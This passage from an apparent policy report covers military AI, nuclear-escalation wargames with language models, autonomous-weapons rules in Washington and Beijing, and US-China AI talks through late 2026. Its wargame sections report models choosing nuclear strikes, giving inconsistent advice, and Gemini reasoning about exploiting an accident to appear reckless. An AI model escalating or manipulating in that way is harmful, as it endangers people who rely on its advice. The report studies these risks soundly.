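The developer's nationality didn't predict much about how often a model chose nuclear options. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek were among those that chose them most often, while ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least often. The country the models were advising made a bigger difference. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

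The inconsistency may worry a commander more than the averages, because a staff officer who asked a model a question only once would not see it. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others.

The language in which a model writes its analysis can also affect its decisions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a scenario in which only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. It launched in 93 percent of runs when the English prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, and in 37 percent when the prompt told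 it to reason in Japanese instead. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese, but not Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, so the results of these studies don't show how the models would advise a PLA officer who works in Chinese.

Two studies from 2024 started much of this research, using models that are now long out of date. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. In each simulation, one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, and GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual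 safety training, used them in about 7 percent.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a hypothetical crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. It then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for targeting. The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people, since describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

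The 2024 and 2026 experiments differ too much to show a trend from GPT-4, which never used nuclear weapons, to the later models, which used them in nearly every game. But it is still hard to predict when a model will escalate, a problem Rivera and colleagues found in earlier models.

### Do people follow bad advice?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Their 9,000 participants came from nine countries, including China and Russia, where all the participants were city dwellers. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.

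Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants were also more likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow an AI's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. Those figures include the trials in which the AI was right, which were about half of the total. When it was wrong, the rates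 were roughly 8 and 18 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people undervalue good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion seems too strong. If the AI was right in only half of the trials, a figure of 45 percent would mean that people rejected about nine-tenths of its correct advice. The count probably includes many people who had already given the correct answer and kept it.

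The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. They weren't exhausted or under fire, and they hadn't spent months with a system that was nearly always right. The last difference could matter, because an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a system improves, its users may check it less and so miss more of the mistakes that remain.

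Commanders can also order their staff to trust software more than it deserves, and then the staff's own scepticism hardly matters. Early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants, said that operators had only seconds to consider each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use instead reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept.

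### Accidents that look like orders

Payne built accidents into his games. Whenever a side made a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that side learned that the change was an accident. Some models then tried to exploit their accidents. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use that reputation to secure its gains.

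Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and the accident rule caused it in the other two by making GPT-5.2's moves more severe than intended. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that accidents only ever made moves more severe and happened 46 times in 21 games. Both accidents that led to all-out war ended the game immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain them, and the rules hid from the opponent that they were accidents. The games therefore illustrate how an accident could cause a war, but they don't show how likely that is or whether a phone call would have prevented it.

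The wargame by Lamparth and colleagues is closer to a real crisis between the United States and China. In its second half, the US president has used the new AI weapon, which misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The experts responded differently depending on whether China was escalating or trying to preserve the status quo. This modestly suggests that both sides can contain an accident if the injured side holds back. However, the experts were playing the Americans, who knew that the weapon had malfunctioned, and nobody played the Chinese leaders, who would have had to decide whether to believe that.

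Without evidence, Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt an American claim that a software error caused an attack, because a government that had attacked on purpose could say the same thing. Records of how the weapon selected its target might help, and the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 NDAA would require American systems to keep them. But Washington would still have to be willing to show them to Beijing during a crisis.

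### From a simulated war to a real one

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three 2026 experiments on language models, and its results varied widely with the set-up. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's experiment, chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its crisis answers for Jensen and colleagues, and launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of Touchent's scenario. These rates don't measure quite the same thing, since a long game offers more chances to escalate than a single question does. It is hard to tell from them how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

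Some of the difference comes from the prompts and the rules. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. The prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game, partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. In Payne's games, the side that made the more severe move gained territory, so escalating was to some extent a good strategy. Some scenarios also warned that the opportunity might not come again.

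Making models choose from a fixed list of options also distorts the results. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models picked it in 19 percent of the crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. A real president can also stall, consult allies or send a private message.

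Payne suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis. A model can write about fear, but it has no family or anything else to lose in a nuclear attack.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that these games provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a war. It also offers a plausible explanation for the escalation. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Models learn from these writings and public statements, but not from the private meetings where officials express their doubts. This is a good reason not to treat models as stand-ins for presidents. It is also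 a reason for concern if models are going to be advisers, because they may repeat other people's bluffs as sincere advice.

As far as anyone knows, no state lets a language model decide whether to use force. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that strategists already use models for advice. For that advice to cause a war, a model would have to recommend something similar in a real crisis, the recommendation would have to reach someone with authority, and that person would have to accept it, perhaps despite others' objections. None of these experiments tested all of those steps, so the 95 percent figure is almost useless for estimating the probability of war.

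The experiments give a strong reason to keep language models away from decisions about nuclear threats. A model's advice can change when a question is reworded slightly or just asked again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A model that answers cautiously in a thousand tests could still give a reckless answer in a crisis its testers hadn't imagined.

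### Could AI prevent mistakes instead?

People also make terrible mistakes without AI, and sometimes even when it gives them correct information. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The case complicates any argument for human control based on the Patriot, because here the human judgement was at fault.

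Automation also saves lives when it works. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success", as SpaceNews reported, despite the deaths of the three airmen. If an officer had needed to approve every shot, the Tornado might have survived, but an Iraqi missile might have got through. AI probably has the best chance of reducing errors in identification, because armed forces can measure it by giving software and crews the same recorded radar tracks and counting the mistakes each makes. The tests should include unusual cases, such as an airliner off its route, because a system that does well on average may still get one of these wrong, and that mistake could start a war.

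Another hope is that AI will give leaders more time. If software can sort intelligence in minutes instead of hours, a president who has a day to respond could spend more of it thinking, or talking to Beijing. The critic of Payne's accident rule suggests going further and using AI as a check that could veto or de-escalate an attack but never start one. This has some appeal for a nuclear launch, because a mistaken veto would usually be less dangerous than a mistaken attack. It would suit missile defence badly, because even a few seconds' delay matters there.

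Faster analysis gives leaders more time only if they are willing to wait. Kahn and colleagues write that software such as Maven was key to how American forces attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. The forces seem to have used much of the time it saved to carry out more strikes.

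## What are the two armed forces building, and what limits do they accept?

Neither the United States nor China publicly requires a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. Both say that humans must keep some control, but their definitions are loose enough to allow the weapons they are buying.

### American drones and targeting software

The Pentagon gave autonomy its own heading for the first time in its fiscal 2026 budget request, asking for $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, many of which people fly by remote control, so the total overstates what the Pentagon planned to spend on autonomous weapons. For fiscal 2027 it asked for about $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, up from a budget of roughly $226 million the year before. Nearly all of the increase depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill, so the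 Pentagon may get far less than it requested.

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. It had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The newer Drone Dominance Program is supposed to spend about $1 billion on hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. A pilot still steers many drones of this type by video feed, so the order may include few autonomous weapons.

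US Central Command first used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed and costing about $35,000, in combat when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. If a person gives such a drone the coordinates of a building and it flies there, it works more like a slow, cheap cruise missile than like a Harpy. The Air Force is also developing uncrewed fighters to fly alongside piloted jets, a more ambitious programme that is less advanced. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October.

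American forces reportedly used AI mostly for decision support in the campaigns of early 2026. In February, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Palantir's software during the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the raid is not publicly known. In the Iran campaign, Central Command's staff reportedly used Claude to assess intelligence, help identify targets and simulate battles.

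These accounts show that officers were already using language models in real operations, although for narrower tasks than those that produced erratic results in wargames. None of them shows that software chose a target and attacked it without a person's approval.

### Chinese drones and "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour, "informatization" linked them through sensors and networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI throughout. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". PLA writers expect the side that understands the battlefield faster to win, with uncrewed systems doing much of the fighting. Some also insist that AI should carry out commanders' plans and never replace commanders. It is hard to tell what they would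 do when waiting for a commander means losing the advantage of speed.

China already flies many military drones, but the TB-001 and BZK-005 aircraft that regularly appear near Taiwan are remotely operated. China also bought the Harpy from Israel in the 1990s and later paraded a similar weapon of its own, the ASN-301, so it has probably had weapons that select their own targets for decades. The Mitchell Institute, an American think tank that studies air power, estimated in early 2026 that China had based at least 200 obsolete J-6 fighters, converted into drones, at airfields near the Taiwan Strait. These aircraft need very little intelligence to be useful, because even a crude drone can force a defender to fire an expensive missile at it.

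Other systems have appeared mainly in displays. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed large uncrewed submarines, robotic ground vehicles and several uncrewed combat aircraft. In January 2026, Chinese state television broadcast footage of a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. The parade didn't show whether the submarines work or how many the navy has, and the televised test is limited evidence of reliability because organisers tend to film tests they expect to succeed. The GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, seems closer to routine service. In November 2025, the air force released footage of one flying with crewed jets.

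Procurement records are good evidence of what PLA units want, because the units are offering money for it. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University studied more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA and its suppliers awarded in 2023 and 2024. Many winners were private companies and universities, not just traditional state-owned arms makers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found that PLA units were asking suppliers for software that combines sensor data, finds targets and helps commanders decide. They also wanted better control of uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon is buying quite similar technology. But a request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working product, and the most sensitive projects are unlikely to appear in public records.

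Claims about performance need even more care. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said human planners would have needed 48 hours. The comparison shows that the software is fast, but not whether its assessments were good.

In its December 2025 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon assessed that the PLA is pursuing AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, and cyber and information operations. It also judged that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones. The Pentagon has an interest in describing a formidable rival when it asks for money, but the procurement records broadly support its list. Nobody outside China can properly compare the two countries' spending on military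 AI and drones, because the Chinese government published a defence budget of about 1.9 trillion yuan for 2026 without stating how much would go to either.

### What the Pentagon means by "appropriate"

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva, the United States said the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander may exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon, even if nobody approves the target it later picks.

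Most US autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military can field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Among other things, they must be satisfied that the weapon will finish its attacks within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Lawyers also review the weapon, and engineers must test it under realistic conditions.

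Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. A missile that pursues a target selected by an operator is exempt because it counts as semi-autonomous. A supervised defensive weapon, such as a ship's close-in gun, is also exempt when it protects a crewed ship or base from a sudden attack. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to weapons that defend deployed drones. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

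The directive therefore requires identifiable people to take responsibility for approving an autonomous weapon, but doesn't ban any category of them. This requirement could still stop a bad design, but outsiders can't easily judge how often it has, because the Pentagon doesn't routinely publish the decisions.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 was still the Pentagon's rule in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to turn parts of it into law. The policy around it had loosened by then. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI. He also set up a process for waiving requirements that don't come from a statute, a category that includes the directive. It isn't clear that anyone has used the process to waive it, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask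 how long the directive will last.

### China's test for an "unacceptable" weapon

China set out its position in papers to the same Geneva talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In April 2018, its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. In a July 2022 working paper, China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

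An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expected of it.

The paper presents these as basic characteristics, and most readers take it to mean that a weapon must have all five to fall into the category. Hardly any army would want a weapon that can't be stopped and doesn't distinguish the enemy from its own troops. Even the Harpy falls outside the category, because it attacks only radar transmitters. China could therefore accept a ban on the whole category without giving up any weapon it is known to have.

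Weapons in the "acceptable" category may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. Requiring that people can stop a weapon "at any time" would constrain a drone that has to work through jamming. However, the paper doesn't explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category, which would include many of the weapons that worry other governments.

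### One swarm under both rules

Suppose a commander launches 40 armed drones to search a ten-kilometre square for mobile missile launchers. The drones compare their sensor data with a stored profile, divide the targets among themselves and attack. They shut down after an hour. An operator can watch their progress and recall them by radio. Their software doesn't change during the mission.

Under Directive 3000.09, this is an autonomous weapon because no person selects the particular launchers. The exemption for defensive weapons doesn't apply because it is offensive. The Pentagon could field it if the senior officials approved it twice and testing showed that the drones reliably told launchers from lorries. The commander would exercise human judgement by choosing the type of target, the square and the hour.

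The Chinese test permits the swarm more easily. The swarm is lethal, but it doesn't count as unacceptable because an operator can stop it, it attacks only one type of target and it doesn't learn. It would count as acceptable if its users could also follow the laws of war, for instance by keeping it out of a square full of civilian lorries.

Changing the design shows where the two rules come apart:

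| The swarm | Directive 3000.09 | China's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks each launcher before the drones attack | Permitted without senior review, because the weapon is semi-autonomous | Acceptable if people can suspend the attack |
| The drones pick the launchers and an operator can recall them | Permitted if senior officials approve | Acceptable on the same condition |
| The drones pick the launchers and jamming prevents a recall | Could be permitted if reviewers trust the limits on time and area | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
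| The drones attack anything warm, learn new behaviour and can't be stopped | Not permitted, because nobody could predict its effects or use it lawfully | Unacceptable |

The swarm in the third row matters most in practice. Jamming is common in modern war, so an armed force that expects to lose its radio links has a strong reason to build drones that can fight without them. American officials would have to decide whether limiting the swarm to an hour and a ten-kilometre square was enough. Chinese officials could say that the swarm fell outside the ban, and nothing in their paper would contradict them. Both governments could build this swarm and still truthfully say that they insist on human control.

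### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also refused to let a supplier limit how it uses AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary for defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement. But they demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

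The two sides thus disagreed less about the weapons than about who could enforce the restriction. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced at the end of February, shows which wording the government would accept. It bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each target, so the restriction is weaker than it may sound, and the Pentagon could weaken it further by changing its policy.

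A federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September 2026 to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

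The dispute suggests that the administration is comfortable with limits it can interpret and revise by itself, and much less comfortable with limits an outsider can enforce. But a contract with a supplier is different from an agreement with a rival state, and a president might accept from Xi a condition that the Pentagon rejected from a company.

### Votes at the United Nations

The American position has changed sharply in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions aren't legally binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, first approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. The United States supported it. China was one of eight states that abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2024) recorded that China abstained again the following year, when only Belarus, North Korea and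 Russia voted against.

In 2025 the United States joined the opponents. The table includes two other resolutions the Assembly adopted on the same day, with vote totals from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained |
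| December 2024, General Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025, General Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025, General Assembly | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| 1 December 2025, General Assembly | AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Did not oppose |

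The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons was fairly mild, calling on the parties to the CCW to finish a set of elements for a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The one on military AI mainly arranged for governments to exchange views in Geneva for three days. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), American diplomats now objected that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. They were worried about what might follow the talks, since the talks themselves would hardly have constrained the Pentagon.

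The nuclear resolution demanded human control and oversight over all of nuclear command, control and communications, including any systems that use AI. The United States voted against it, as did Britain, France and Russia. A government could insist that a human make the launch decision and still object to a broader demand that covers its sensors and communications, so the vote doesn't mean that the United States wants AI to launch nuclear weapons. But it did make it easier for China to look more cautious than the United States.

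China's abstentions deserve some scepticism too. Abstaining lets China avoid both voting with Russia against a popular resolution and supporting the push for a treaty. The resolution still has wide support, with 163 states voting for the latest version in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### Voluntary declarations

The United States once took the lead on voluntary rules. Its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI calls for governments to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems and to be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. China has not endorsed the declaration. The declaration closely follows existing American policy, so following it required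 much less change from the United States than from a government without a comparable review system.

The conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also produced voluntary texts. The United States and China both endorsed a general "call to action" at the first conference, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

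### The Geneva talks in 2026

The CCW talks were the best chance of a binding rule because the major military powers take part, but any of the 128 parties can block a decision. On 5 September 2026, the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), a step towards possible treaty negotiations. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of weakening the text. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work towards a treaty, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel, but not China, among the main opponents of negotiations.

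The parties met again in November to decide whether to negotiate. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A more cautious proposal, which most states supported early in the week, would have set a 2028 deadline.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then weakened step by step. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol", which would be legally binding, with "instrument", which might not be. On Friday night, the treaty's supporters offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for negotiations and mentioned "prohibitions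 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold blames Russia for the final changes and both Russia and the United States for weakening the text earlier. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, so he is hardly neutral, but other campaigners made the same accusation, and the American votes in New York are consistent with it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, however, called the outcome a "significant achievement". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments will work on a possible accord until 2028 but have not committed to binding rules.

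The majority could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after the CCW had failed to ban them. Neither the United States nor China has joined the landmine treaty.

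## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Outside the United Nations, the United States and China have made one commitment on military AI that both governments have published. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader agreement. He said that Donald Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen the day before, had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions that AI makes. As of 5 December, only the United States had described that agreement, and no joint text had appeared.

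### One session in Geneva and one sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi discussed AI at a summit on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the governments. They also agreed to resume high-level military contacts, which China had cut back in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although press reports before the summit had predicted that they would. The two governments left AI to civilian officials and crisis communication to the military, and have mostly kept the subjects separate since.

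The AI talks took place only once during Biden's presidency, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Other civilian agencies sent people too, but neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces. The delegates discussed technological risks and global governance, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News.

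Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the lack of progress in Geneva to mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who mainly wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Better-matched teams might have made more progress on the safety of AI models, but they could hardly have settled how armies use AI, since nobody at the talks represented a military.

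Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they agreed that humans must keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and they wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". CCTV News reported the same two commitments in Chinese, in nearly the same words. Because each government told its own public about the commitments, neither can easily deny them later.

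The commitment was modest. The two governments issued separate accounts of it and signed nothing. They didn't define "human control" or say where a decision to use nuclear weapons begins. They announced no further talks to settle these questions, and Biden had two months left in office.

### Trump and Xi start again

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and mostly discussed trade. Xi mentioned AI as one of several areas where the two countries might cooperate, but neither government announced a commitment on it. Defence officials made slightly more progress that week. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Malaysia and said afterwards that they had agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems.

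AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to CCTV News, the presidents had a constructive exchange about it and agreed that their governments should hold talks. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that the two sides had also agreed in principle on a channel for AI incidents. Neither agreement was specifically about weapons.

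Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's side of the trade negotiations, met again on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent called the meeting, which covered trade and AI, "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). Chinese state radio counts it as the first AI dialogue between the two governments under Trump and places it within the trade negotiations (China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026)). This arrangement suits bargaining over chips and commercial models better than talks about weapons, because neither a treasury secretary nor a vice premier for the economy has command over weapons.

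### What the September summit set up

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026 and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure AI development is "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump resisted curbs on the day of the meeting. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

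The summit produced two arrangements on AI, which the White House described in a fact sheet late on 25 September. One was a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two governments would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not a system that surpasses humans. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), gives the date as November.

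The other arrangement was "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be to qualify, or what one side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said that either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. By 17 November, officials hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

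Rudd told CCTV News in early October that, as he understood it, the channel was already running, but in November Bessent was still talking about an agreement to establish one. Both could be right if officials had exchanged contact details but not procedures.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was really a teleprinter link. The Americans and Soviets signed a memorandum on it in June 1963 and opened the line in August. An annex to the memorandum specified the cable routes and the machines at each end. Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable for AI.

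Separately, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in the Chinese wording. Xinhua mentions this after the eight numbered outcomes, in the same sentence as the search for the remains of American servicemen missing in China. Both governments said they would speed up the work, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither connected it to AI, but it may do more to reduce the dangers of military AI than the SI Dialogue, because it concerns the officers who would have to deal with a stray drone.

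A recent American mistake shows how the gap between the two projects could matter. According to a CNN report from 19 September, retold by CCTV News, American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report had wrongly linked it to nuclear material. At the last moment, an officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst had prepared it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. If the ship had been Chinese and the Americans had boarded it, the published terms don't specify whether Washington should have explained the error through the AI channel, through a military line or not at all.

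The governments also described one September outcome differently. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and "respects" the American wording, and that countries could keep discussing the matter and look for a consensus (Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026)). The spokesperson did not adopt the term. The name hardly matters, but the White House had announced as agreed something that China had only acknowledged.

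### Did the dialogue meet in November?

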